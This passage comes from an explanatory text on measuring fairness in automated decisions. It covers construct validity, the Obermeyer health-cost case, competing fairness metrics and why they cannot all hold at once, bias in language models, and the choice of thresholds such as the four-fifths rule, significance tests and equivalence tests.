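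A mistake at any of these steps carries over into the result. If managers underrate people from one group, the tester can apply the formula correctly and still get the wrong answer.

### Constructs and stand-ins

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe these steps in the language of the social sciences. A construct is something researchers care about but cannot observe directly, such as social class, a teacher's effectiveness or the risk that someone will commit another crime. They must infer it from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to biased algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and the measure used for it, and that computer scientists often miss this mismatch because they treat the two as the same.

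Even measuring height requires assumptions, for example about shoes or people who use wheelchairs. Heights on dating websites are less reliable, since men exaggerate more often than women do, and by larger amounts. Averaging many measurements tends to cancel out random errors, but not errors that differ between groups.

The British benefits system Universal Credit measured monthly income by adding up the wages a claimant received within a one-month period. If someone received one month's pay on 30 March and the next on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same period. The system would add them correctly but record twice the person's real monthly salary, and the person could lose benefits.

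Jacobs and Wallach recommend two kinds of check, one of which is for reliability. A measurement is reliable if it stays the same when the thing it measures has not changed. Tim Clifford, an experienced teacher in New York, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that inferred teachers' effectiveness from their pupils' test results. Hardly anyone's teaching changes that much in a year, so the scores were probably unreliable.

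Construct validity is about whether a measurement means what people take it to mean. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and the table shows how each applies to the managers' ratings.

| Aspect of validity | What to check | Example for managers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the results look plausible | Obviously excellent employees get good ratings |
| Content | Whether the stand-in covers the whole construct and nothing else | Ratings ignore the help that people give colleagues |
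| Convergent | Whether it agrees with other sound measurements | Ratings match records of errors and output |
| Discriminant | Whether it picks up something else | Ratings depend on who has lunch with the manager |
| Predictive | Whether it predicts related facts that did not go into it | Highly rated people also do well in their next job |
| Hypothesis | Whether it supports well-founded ideas about the construct | Ratings improve after good training |
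| Consequential | What happens when people use it | Employees hide mistakes to protect their ratings |

Validity is a matter of degree, so an auditor cannot simply mark it as present or absent. This seemingly technical check also involves values, because the consequential aspect of validity requires someone to judge whether the consequences are acceptable.

### When cost stood in for need

The best-known example of a bad stand-in comes from American health care. Health systems there use commercial software to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Unusually for outside researchers,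 they could see the algorithm's input data, its scores, the quantity it predicted and what later happened to the patients.

The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The principle was to help the people who needed care most, but the software measured need by predicting how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year. It did not use race as an input.

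Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. Their later costs were similar: at the median score, $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Anyone who checked the software only against costs would have found little wrong with it. But the Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and other measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

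Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated Black patients' need. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to poorer relations between Black patients and the health system.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions was less suited to saving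 money, since the highest-risk group then accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

Doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at random from those with similar scores.

The study covered one hospital, and the number of chronic conditions is itself a stand-in for need. That count probably misses conditions in people who seldom see a doctor. If it missed more conditions in Black patients, the real difference in health was larger than the study found.

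Researchers disagree about whether ordinary validity checks would have caught the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have approved cost as reliable and well measured. Jacobs and Wallach treat the same case as a clear failure of validity, because patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. The difference comes from what the evaluator takes the score to measure. If a standard required a provider to "validate" its model without specifying what the score should measure, the provider could pass by comparing predicted costs with actual costs.

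### The main measures

The formulas in machine learning research start from data that someone has already accepted, as the hiring example does. Below, P(selected) is the probability that the tool selects a member of a group, and P(selected given qualified) is the probability that it selects a qualified member of that group.

- **Demographic parity**, or statistical parity: P(selected) is the same in every group.
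- **Equal opportunity**: P(selected given qualified) is the same in every group. This probability is the true positive rate, or TPR.
- **Equalised odds**: the TPR is the same in every group, and so is P(selected given unqualified), the false positive rate or FPR.
- **Predictive parity**: P(qualified given selected) is the same in every group. This probability is the precision, or positive predictive value (PPV).
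- **Calibration within groups**: for every score s, P(qualified given score s) = s in every group.
- **Individual fairness**: for any two applicants x and y, the difference between P(x selected) and P(y selected) is no larger than d(x, y), a number that expresses how much they differ in ways that matter for the job.

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced the terms equal opportunity and equalised odds in 2016. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, show how to calculate the rates from the four kinds of correct and incorrect decision:

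TPR = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

FPR = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

PPV = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

| Measure | Quantity | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 100/200 = 50% | 38/100 = 38% | No |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 80/100 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | TPR | 80/100 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% | Yes |
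| | FPR | 20/100 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | PPV | 80/100 = 80% | 24/38 = 63% | No |

So the supplier can truthfully advertise equal error rates, while a critic can also be right that the tool's selections are less accurate for group B. This difference in precision could lead an employer to distrust every interviewee from group B, because 37% of them will be unqualified, compared with 20% of those from group A.

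The table leaves out calibration because the example contains only decisions, not scores. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher illustrates calibration with a college that scores applicants from 1 to 10 on their chances of graduating. If 70% of men with a score of 7 graduate but only 60% of women with that score do, the college has a reason to prefer a man with a 7 to a woman with a 7. A weaker version of calibration requires only that each score correspond to the same graduation rate for men and women, whatever that rate is.

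Individual fairness is missing because someone first has to choose d, the measure of how different two applicants are. If two applicants differ by 0.05 on d, their chances of selection may differ by no more than five percentage points. A tool with a fixed pass mark will usually violate this, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of the mark have chances of 100% and zero. Deciding who is similar is the harder problem. Dwork and colleagues suggested using the best available approximation of similarity "as agreed upon by society", but Jacobs and Wallach object that similarity is as contested as fairness.

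Measures that compare groups have a different weakness, because they can miss differences within each group. Suppose a tool selects 60% of qualified younger men and 60% of qualified older women, but 100% of qualified younger women and 100% of qualified older men, and that these four groups are the same size. The TPR is 80% for men, women, younger people and older people, so the tool satisfies equal opportunity by sex and by age. A tester would notice the lower rates for younger men and older women only by looking at sex and age together.

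### The principle and the assumption behind each measure

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that helps connect these formulas with moral theories. They hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever morally arbitrary group they belong to. If being qualified is what justifies getting an interview, the principle leads to equalised odds. If nothing in the data justifies a difference, the principle leads to demographic parity.

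| Measure | A principle it can express | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fair equality of opportunity | Recorded differences in qualifications are wrong, or should not count |
| Equal opportunity | Formal equality of opportunity, for qualified people | The data identify qualified people equally well in each group |
| Equalised odds | Formal equality of opportunity, for everyone | The data identify qualified and unqualified people equally well in each group |
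| Predictive parity and calibration | Giving the same evidence the same weight | The recorded outcome is equally accurate for each group |
| Individual fairness | Treating like cases alike | Someone can measure relevant similarity |

People can easily switch from one formula to another while still describing the principle in the same words. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe LinkedIn's aim as equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates, who should get similar scores whatever group they belong to. Taken literally, this means comparing the scores of equally qualified people, as equalised odds does. But LinkedIn uses predictive parity, which compares the outcomes of people with the same score. In the hiring example, qualified applicants have the same chance in both groups, but the tool still fails predictive parity.

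Assumptions about the data matter just as much. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler et al., 2016) distinguishes people's real attributes (the "construct space") from the recorded data (the "observed space"). Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone who calls a decision fair has to assume something about it. One possible assumption, or "worldview", is "what you see is what you get", which holds that the data match reality except for small distortions. Another is "we're all equal", which holds that the groups do not really differ, so any difference between them in the data is a distortion.

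Someone who believes that "what you see is what you get" accepts that 50% of group A and 30% of group B really are qualified, so equalised odds or calibration is a sensible test. Someone who believes that "we're all equal" thinks the 30% is a mistake. In that case equal opportunity relies on false labels, and demographic parity is the natural choice. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) discusses the same choice for arrest records like those in ISO/IEC's example, where the choice depends on whether both groups really reoffend equally often.

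*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that these assumptions explain much of the disagreement between supporters of individual and group fairness. People who believe that we're all equal can build that belief into their measure of similarity. A rejected applicant who had a better raw score than a successful applicant from the other group then has grounds for complaint only if they dispute that belief.

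People can sometimes test these worldviews. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, used blood tests to check whether costs reflected illness. An employer could similarly give a work trial to applicants from both groups, including some whom the tool had rejected. But no test can settle the matter for people who accept that the 30% is accurate and support demographic parity on moral grounds, because they think the employer should help make up for bad schools.

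In *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, Roy, Rizou and colleagues (2025) show how much of an existing gap each fairness measure can leave in place. They trained classifiers on a well-known dataset to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and treated that prediction as the favourable outcome. In the data, women are about 36% as likely as men to earn that much. A classifier that satisfied equal opportunity largely reproduced the gap. One that aimed for demographic parity gave the favourable prediction to 26% of women and 28% of men, but it also produced more false positives among women.

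They also trained a classifier to equalise men and women within each occupation. Among the 5% of people with the largest capital gains, it gave the favourable prediction to 90% of men and 86% of women. Among everyone else, it gave that prediction to 24% of men and 22% of women. A comparison by sex would show almost none of this difference between wealth groups. But the example probably exaggerates the problem, because capital gains are themselves a kind of income.

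### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, was biased. It compared false positive rates and found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black people were more likely than white people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, compared precision instead and replied that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups.

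Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short equation why both could be right. The equation follows from the definitions. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

1. The group has p × N qualified people, of whom the tool selects TPR × p × N. These are the true positives.
2. Since PPV is the share of selected people who are qualified, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive.
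3. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. The group has (1 − p) × N unqualified people. Dividing the number of false positives by this number gives the false positive rate.

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For the hiring tool, this gives:

Group A: (0.5/0.5) × (0.20/0.80) × 0.80 = 0.20

Group B: (0.3/0.7) × (14/24) × 0.80 = 0.20

The first factor, which depends on the base rate, is 1 for group A and 0.43 for group B. If both groups have the same TPR, they can have the same FPR only if the factor containing PPV is larger for group B, which requires a lower PPV in that group.

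The supplier could instead raise the precision for group B to 80% while keeping the TPR at 80%. The equation then gives an FPR of about 8.6%, or 6 of the 70 unqualified applicants. The tool would have to reject 8 of the 14 unqualified applicants it now selects. Unqualified applicants in group A would be more than twice as likely to get an interview as those in group B. The selection rate for group B would also fall from 38% to 30%, moving the tool further from demographic parity.

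In the COMPAS data, police later rearrested 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. At those rates, equal precision and equal true positive rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times as high as for white defendants. No adjustment to the tool could avoid this without changing the precision or true positive rate for at least one group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered calibration together with two further conditions: qualified people should have the same average score in each group, and so should unqualified people. A short argument shows the conflict. Call the average score of qualified people u and that of unqualified people v. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group must equal its base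 rate:

p × u + (1 − p) × v = p, and therefore v = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − u)

If u and v are the same in both groups but p differs, this can hold for both groups only if u = 1 and v = 0. Every qualified person must then have a score of 1 and every unqualified person a score of 0. So all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

Equalised odds also conflicts with demographic parity. If a tool satisfies equalised odds, the gap in selection rates is (TPR − FPR) multiplied by the difference in base rates. For the hiring tool, that is 0.6 × 20 percentage points, which gives the 12-point gap in the table. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones, which would make it useless.

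### Does a standard have to choose?

Anyone who sets a test has to choose between predictive parity and equal error rates. Jacobs and Wallach think this choice is about values. Predictive parity ensures that a score means the same thing for every group, while equal error rates ensure that a system doesn't make mistakes more often for one group than another. Jacobs and Wallach object to debating the choice in mathematical terms because that makes it harder for the people most affected by a system to take part.

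The right fairness measure depends partly on what happens to the people a system selects. A false positive is serious if it keeps someone in jail. In an example by the philosopher Clinton Castro, which Fleisher discusses, a court uses risk scores to offer free anger management counselling. Among people who would not have become violent, more men than women receive the offer, but this hardly seems unjust to men. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that unequal calibration is unfair in some cases and not in others. An argument for using a measure in criminal justice therefore may not apply to hiring.

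Companies already use different fairness measures. LinkedIn uses predictive parity for scarce opportunities, such as appearing high in a recruiter's search results. When a system does not distribute anything scarce, as when it recommends jobs to a member, LinkedIn checks whether the quality of service for each group meets an absolute minimum. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues report that Google aims to close gaps in false positive rates. The hiring tool would fail a test of predictive parity but pass one for equal false positive rates. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing that the tool passed a fairness test if the supplier can choose the measure.

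A standard could prescribe a different fairness measure for each kind of use, just as it could with moral principles. It could also require providers to report several measures and explain which they prioritized.

### Are the measures requirements of fairness?

The conflict matters less if some of the measures are not requirements of fairness. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) defends this view with a thought experiment. Each person receives a random coin and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true probability of landing heads. A program uses that probability as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the person's room, and no other method would predict better.

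| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coins and their labels | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| TPR | 9/10 | 6/10 |
| FPR | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| Precision | 9/12 | 6/10 |

The program violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though the two rooms have equal base rates. The errors differ because the coins in room A have biases further from 0.5, which makes them easier to predict. Hedden considers eleven measures and finds that the program satisfies only calibration. Since the program treats nobody unfairly on the basis of their room, Hedden concludes that the other ten are not necessary for fairness.

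In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that real systems infer a person's probability from how other people behaved, rather than reading that person's own probability from a label. Fleisher answers by changing the example so that the coins come from different factory runs, and someone labels each coin according to how earlier coins from the same run landed. The predictions now depend on other coins but still seem fair.

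With this reply, the logical point still holds, but the example is not much more like hiring. Hedden accepts that race and gender, unlike the rooms, affect people's lives and the features that a system uses. Unequal error rates between ethnic groups are therefore better evidence of a problem than those between random rooms. Hedden's argument is also about predictions, but a standard for a hiring tool has to cover decisions, which Hedden agrees can be unfair even when they are based on fair predictions.

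Calibration may not deserve its special status either. Fleisher imagines a city that gives every house the highest risk score for lead paint, to protect all the children. The scores are not calibrated if Black families' houses contain lead more often, but no family has a reasonable complaint. Calibrated scores can also be unfair. A bank could deliberately disadvantage Black applicants by scoring everyone only by their postcode, and its scores would still be calibrated if Black and white people in the same area defaulted equally often. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects the popular idea that calibration makes a score mean the same thing for different groups.

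Calibration can require using group membership. Suppose the coins had no labels and the program's only information was that coins land heads 10% of the time in room A and 30% in room B. Its scores would have to depend on the room to be calibrated within each one. Hedden would be inclined to give up blindness to group membership rather than calibration, but an employer who used ethnic origin in this way would run into legal limits.

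Fleisher proposes treating the measures as evidence of fairness or unfairness, with a strength that depends on the system and its surroundings. This fits the examples better than treating any one formula as a definition. It would support a standard that requires providers to calculate several measures and investigate the differences. A provider with an inconvenient result might find a reason to call the evidence weak, so someone else should be able to check the explanation.

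### Settling for small differences

The proofs concern exact equality, which real systems seldom achieve. If the base rates were 50% and 45%, a tool with the same precision and an 80% true positive rate for both groups would have false positive rates of 20% and about 16%, a gap many people would accept. With the original base rates of 50% and 30%, the false positive rates would be 20% and 8.6%, a gap that is harder to ignore.

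A supplier can also spread the difference over several measures. If the hiring tool selected 10 unqualified applicants from group B instead of 14, the gap in precision would shrink from 17 percentage points to 9, but a 6-point gap in the FPR would appear. The selection rate for group B would also fall to 34%, widening the gap in selection rates to 16 points.

More accurate predictions make it easier to equalize both error rates and precision, but harder to achieve demographic parity as well. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% in both groups, precision would be 95% for group A and 89% for group B, much closer than before. The selection rates would be 50% and 32%, because a more accurate tool selects people at rates closer to each group's base rate. A developer who wants equal error rates and equal precision therefore has good reason to collect better data, but that alone will not produce demographic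 parity.

### Systems that write text

The group measures above count favourable decisions, but a system that writes text often makes none. Roberts and Ziosi distinguish two kinds of harm from bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Harms of allocation occur when people unfairly lose resources or opportunities. Harms of representation occur when a system stereotypes or misrepresents a group. Roberts and Ziosi also include cases where the system works less well for that group.

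The same model can cause both. If an employer uses it to choose which applicants to interview, a tester can count the applicants it selects and calculate every group measure in the hiring example. But if a manager uses it to write references, it doesn't select or reject anyone at that point. The references may still praise men for their talent and women for being helpful, which may affect who gets a job later.

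If the value is that references should not reinforce stereotypes, the concept might be unequal praise for ability, and the stand-in might be words such as "brilliant" and "gifted". A tester could request 500 references for men and 500 for women with identical records, then compare the shares that contain such words. This test would be easy to repeat, but its validity would be doubtful. The word list would miss a sentence such as "She always needed careful supervision", and the result might change if the tester worded the request differently or used another language.

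Roberts and Ziosi add that one language model can form the basis of many products, which then repeat its biases. Developers also update these models often, so a result may soon be out of date. Most existing standards on bias assume a system that sorts cases for a specific purpose. IEEE is working on P3419, a standard with criteria for evaluating language models.

Researchers have begun to examine whether tests for these models measure what they are supposed to. In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues studied four widely used sets of paired sentences for detecting stereotypes in language systems. They found that the tests often lacked a clear account of what they were measuring. A model's score on such a test is hard to interpret, even if the calculation is correct.

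More recent work raises similar doubts about evaluation in general. Developers often use one language model to grade another's output because people cannot read every answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines this practice using measurement theory, including Jacobs and Wallach's account of validity. It distinguishes random errors, which make results inconsistent, from systematic errors, which make them invalid. A grader that always mistakes a regional dialect for rudeness would give consistent but invalid results for the people who speak it. Running the test again would not reveal the mistake, but asking speakers of the dialect to grade a sample might.

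*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that people who evaluate AI have paid too little attention to construct validity, and examines how problems can build up in automated evaluations with several stages. It also credits Jacobs and Wallach with showing that fairness measures routinely measure something other than their stated targets. This overstates their work, since they made a conceptual argument with a few detailed examples and did not survey fairness measures.

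These two works are about evaluation methods in general, so they give a provider reasons for caution but do not identify a bias test it can trust. Until better evidence is available, a provider that tests references should describe the result narrowly. It can report how often the model called men and women "brilliant" in response to certain requests, but it cannot conclude from this that the model is free of gender bias.

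## Deciding how much difference is too much

Once a provider has chosen a fairness measure, someone has to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Almost every system would fail a limit of zero, because chance alone produces small differences. A standard that requires providers to act on only some differences therefore needs a threshold, or a rule about who chooses one.

Choosing a threshold means deciding which mistakes are worse and who should bear them. The hiring tool selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B. It passes under a limit of 15 percentage points, and if the gap is unfair, the rejected applicants in group B are harmed. Under a limit of five points, the supplier has to change the tool. The tool could select seven more people from group B, but only six of those it now rejects are qualified by the employer's definition, so at least one of the seven would be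 unqualified. If the employer has only 138 interview places, five people in group A would have to lose theirs to people in group B.

The right limit also depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose one medical program misses cancer in 5% of the patients who have it in one group and 10% in another. A second program wrongly calls back 5% of healthy patients in one group and 10% in another for a further scan. Both gaps are five points, but a missed cancer can kill a patient, while an unneeded scan takes an afternoon and causes some worry. A committee that applied the same limit to both programs would treat these harms as equal.

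### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold comes from the United States. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and three other agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The agencies wanted a single position because two different sets of federal guidelines existed at the time.

The rule is one paragraph of the Guidelines, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths (80%) of the highest, agencies will "generally" regard this as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. If it is more than four-fifths, they generally will not. Smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they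 are "significant in both statistical and practical terms".

The agencies wrote the rule as a guide for enforcement, not as a definition of discrimination. It mainly determines when an employer must validate a selection procedure, which means producing evidence that the procedure measures something the job requires. The Guidelines require this only when the procedure has an adverse impact. In guidance preserved in an archived copy, EEOC (2025) applied the concept of adverse impact to software used for hiring, promotion and firing.

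For the hiring tool, the ratio is 38/50 = 0.76, so it fails. If it selected two more people from group B, the ratio would be 40/50 = 0.80 and it would pass. The employer could also pass by rejecting five more people from group A, which would lower that group's selection rate to 47.5% and bring the ratio to exactly 0.80. That would be levelling down, since nobody in group B would gain an interview.

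The ratio can give strange results when selection rates are very high or very low. If a background check passes 96% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio is 0.94, which passes easily. But the check rejects 4% of group A and 10% of group B, so members of group B are two and a half times as likely to lose the job because of it. An employer that selects 2% of one group and 1.5% of another fails with a ratio of 0.75, although the gap is only half a percentage point.

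HR-Guide's *EEO*, a reference page for personnel managers, reports that courts have criticised the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for administrative convenience. SIOP's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures*, an article from the professional society for workplace psychologists, explains that federal courts refer to the Guidelines when they discuss a test's validity but decide the case on Title VII. Courts are therefore not bound by the rule, and an employer with a ratio of 0.85, which satisfies it, can still lose.

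### The rule's official status

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, though it acknowledged that they are "still in effect today." It did not mention the four-fifths rule itself. Within the Guidelines, it mainly criticized the duty to validate, for which it counted between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the kind of evidence an employer uses.

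The deeper objection is that fear of liability tempts employers to hire by race, which is also the rationale of President Trump's 2025 order on disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that almost every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, so few employers are free of the temptation. A threshold adds to it. With the hiring tool, for example, an employer could escape scrutiny by selecting two more people from group B.

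Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the same legal test applies to every screening device, namely whether it measures what the job requires. This test is needed because software can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. The argument answers the complaint about validation well, but the temptation to adjust results by group remains.

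Federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be related to the job. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* dates the change to 31 July and predicts that it will have little practical effect on private employers.

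The EEOC plans to go further and rescind the Guidelines, according to *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026), a summary by the law firm Seyfarth. It would rescind the interpretive rules and the recordkeeping requirements in separate steps, and the existing rules apply until it finishes. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the agency had sent a proposal to withdraw "decades-old guidelines" on hiring to the White House for review.

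No final rescission had appeared by early December 2026, so the four-fifths rule is still an official federal rule, but the agency most closely associated with it wants to abolish it. A standards committee could still use the 80% figure, but it would need a better reason than the rule's official status.

### Would following the rule be illegal in Britain?

One expert whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that a standard following the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy under UK equality laws. Roberts and Ziosi use the remark to illustrate how hard it is to standardise fairness internationally. They do not name the expert or give a legal argument for the claim, and whether it is true depends on what "following" the rule means.

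The claim is almost certainly wrong if it refers to calculating the ratio of selection rates and investigating when that ratio falls below 0.80, because the Equality Act 2010, the main discrimination law in Great Britain, does not forbid employers to compare selection rates.

The British test for indirect discrimination resembles the EU test and has no 80% line, so a company would be wrong to treat a ratio of 0.80 as proof that its tool is legal. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 could lose if it had no justification for the tool, and one with 0.76 could win if it had a good one. In the first case, the employer would have broken the law by using an unjustified tool, not by calculating the ratio.

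The claim is most plausible if a standard requires companies to add points for group membership until the ratio reaches 0.80. In Britain that would usually be direct discrimination. Under certain conditions, the Equality Act lets an employer prefer someone from a disadvantaged group over an equally qualified candidate, but this would not cover automatic extra points. The same adjustment would probably break US law too.

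The expert's claim is therefore too strong as a general statement. There is still a good reason not to use the rule as a pass mark in an international standard, since British companies could pass and wrongly conclude that they had met their legal duties.

### Could the difference be chance?

The four-fifths rule compares percentages without regard to how many people are behind them. A significance test takes the numbers into account. It starts by assuming that the tool really selects both groups at the same rate, and works out how often chance would then produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For the hiring tool, the steps are:

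1. The overall selection rate is 138/300 = 46%.
2. The standard error, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance, is √[0.46 × 0.54 × (1/200 + 1/100)] = 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points.
3. Dividing the observed gap by the standard error gives z = 12/6.1, or about 1.97.

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which chance alone would produce about one time in 20. The tool's gap is just large enough to be significant. If the tool had selected one more person from group B, z would be 1.80 and the difference would not be significant. The convention is a value judgement, because a lower threshold would flag more unfair tools but also more fair ones.

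When there are many applicants, the four-fifths rule and the significance test can give different results. Suppose a tool selects 50% of 10,000 applicants in one group and 45% of 10,000 in another. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, but z is about 7, so chance is not a believable explanation. Another 500 applicants in the second group would have been selected at the first group's rate.

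A statistically significant difference can also be tiny. If each group had a million applicants and about half were selected, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be significant. The test only helps to show whether a gap is real. Someone still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter, which is why the Guidelines refer to both statistical and practical significance.

### Who has to prove what

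Using a significance test means treating the tool as acceptable unless there is strong evidence against it. This gives suppliers with little data a perverse advantage, because even a large gap may not reach significance.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof: the gap is presumed too large unless the supplier shows that it lies within a margin chosen beforehand. Regulators do this for generic medicines, whose makers have to show that the body absorbs the drug to nearly the same extent as the original.

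Suppose the hiring tool selected 40 people from group B, which would reduce the gap to 10 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, would run from about −2 to 22 points. Since the range includes zero, the supplier could truthfully report no significant difference. But the supplier would not have shown that the gap is under 10 points, and a critic could correctly say that it might be 20.

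The table applies both tests to the three examples, with a margin of 10 points for the equivalence test.

| Selected in each group | Ratio | Significant difference? | 95% interval for the gap | Gap shown to be under 10 points? |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 and 38 of 100 | 0.76 | Yes, just | 0.2 to 23.8 points | No |
| 100 of 200 and 40 of 100 | 0.80 | No | −1.8 to 21.8 points | No |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | Yes | 3.6 to 6.4 points | Yes |

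In the largest example, the difference is certainly real but within the margin. Whether the tool should pass depends on whether 10 points was a reasonable margin.

Equivalence tests are hard to pass with few applicants. Even if the hiring tool selected exactly half of each group, with 200 and 100 applicants the interval would run from −12 to 12 points, and the supplier would fail. With groups of equal size, it would need almost 200 applicants in each to pass, even with no observed gap. Many small employers can't realistically get that many applicants, but a supplier that can combine results from all its customers could. The supplier should therefore bear the burden of proof where possible, since rejected applicants are much less able to collect the data.

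Courts also have to allocate the burden of proof. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that workers had to persuade the court that an employer's business justification was inadequate. Congress reversed that in 1991 and required employers to prove the justification.

The Office of Legal Counsel would make the employer's task much easier. It treats aptitude tests and background checks as presumptively related to the job, and asks only for a rational link to a valid business purpose. A worker who proposes a less harmful alternative would have to prove that it works equally well, including on cost, and would lose if that was reasonably debatable. The employer would still formally have a burden, but the worker would have to prove most of the case, usually without access to the software.

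### Small and intersecting groups

All these methods work badly for small groups. Suppose a tool selects 50% of people in every group on average, and a tester checks whether each group's observed rate is at least four-fifths of that, or 40%. A group of 10 people fails if the tool happens to select three or fewer, which has a probability of 17%. If the tester checks 12 such groups, the chance that at least one fails is about 90%, even though the tool treats them all alike.

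A significance test avoids most of these false alarms but misses real problems. If the tool selected from a group of 10 people at a true rate of 30%, an exact test against the known rate of 50% would detect the difference about 15% of the time.

Looking at several characteristics together quickly produces groups of this size. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so the 300 applicants in the hiring example would average fewer than eight per combination. Testing one characteristic at a time keeps the groups larger but can hide differences, as the earlier example of older women and younger men showed.

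When numbers are too small to be reliable, the Uniform Guidelines let agencies consider results over a longer period or from the same procedure elsewhere. Pooling results this way suits a widely sold tool, as long as the supplier does not keep changing it. Statisticians can also estimate a small group's rate partly from the results of similar groups. This makes the estimates more stable, but it pulls those for unusual groups towards the average and could hide a group that the tool treats exceptionally badly.

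Because the tool is software, a tester can create thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in details suggesting sex, age or ethnic origin, and see whether its decisions change. The test is therefore not limited by the number of real applicants. But it would not reveal that a tool penalises career breaks, for example, unless the tester thought to vary them.

A standard could exempt groups below a minimum size from numerical limits. This is sensible if it prevents companies from reporting statistical noise as fact, but it would be unfair if they then stopped checking those groups for bias, because members of small minorities would have the least protection. For those groups, companies could review individual decisions and ask the people affected what went wrong.

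### Who should set the number?

A standards committee could set one numerical limit for every system, let each sector set its own, or require each developer to set and justify one before testing.

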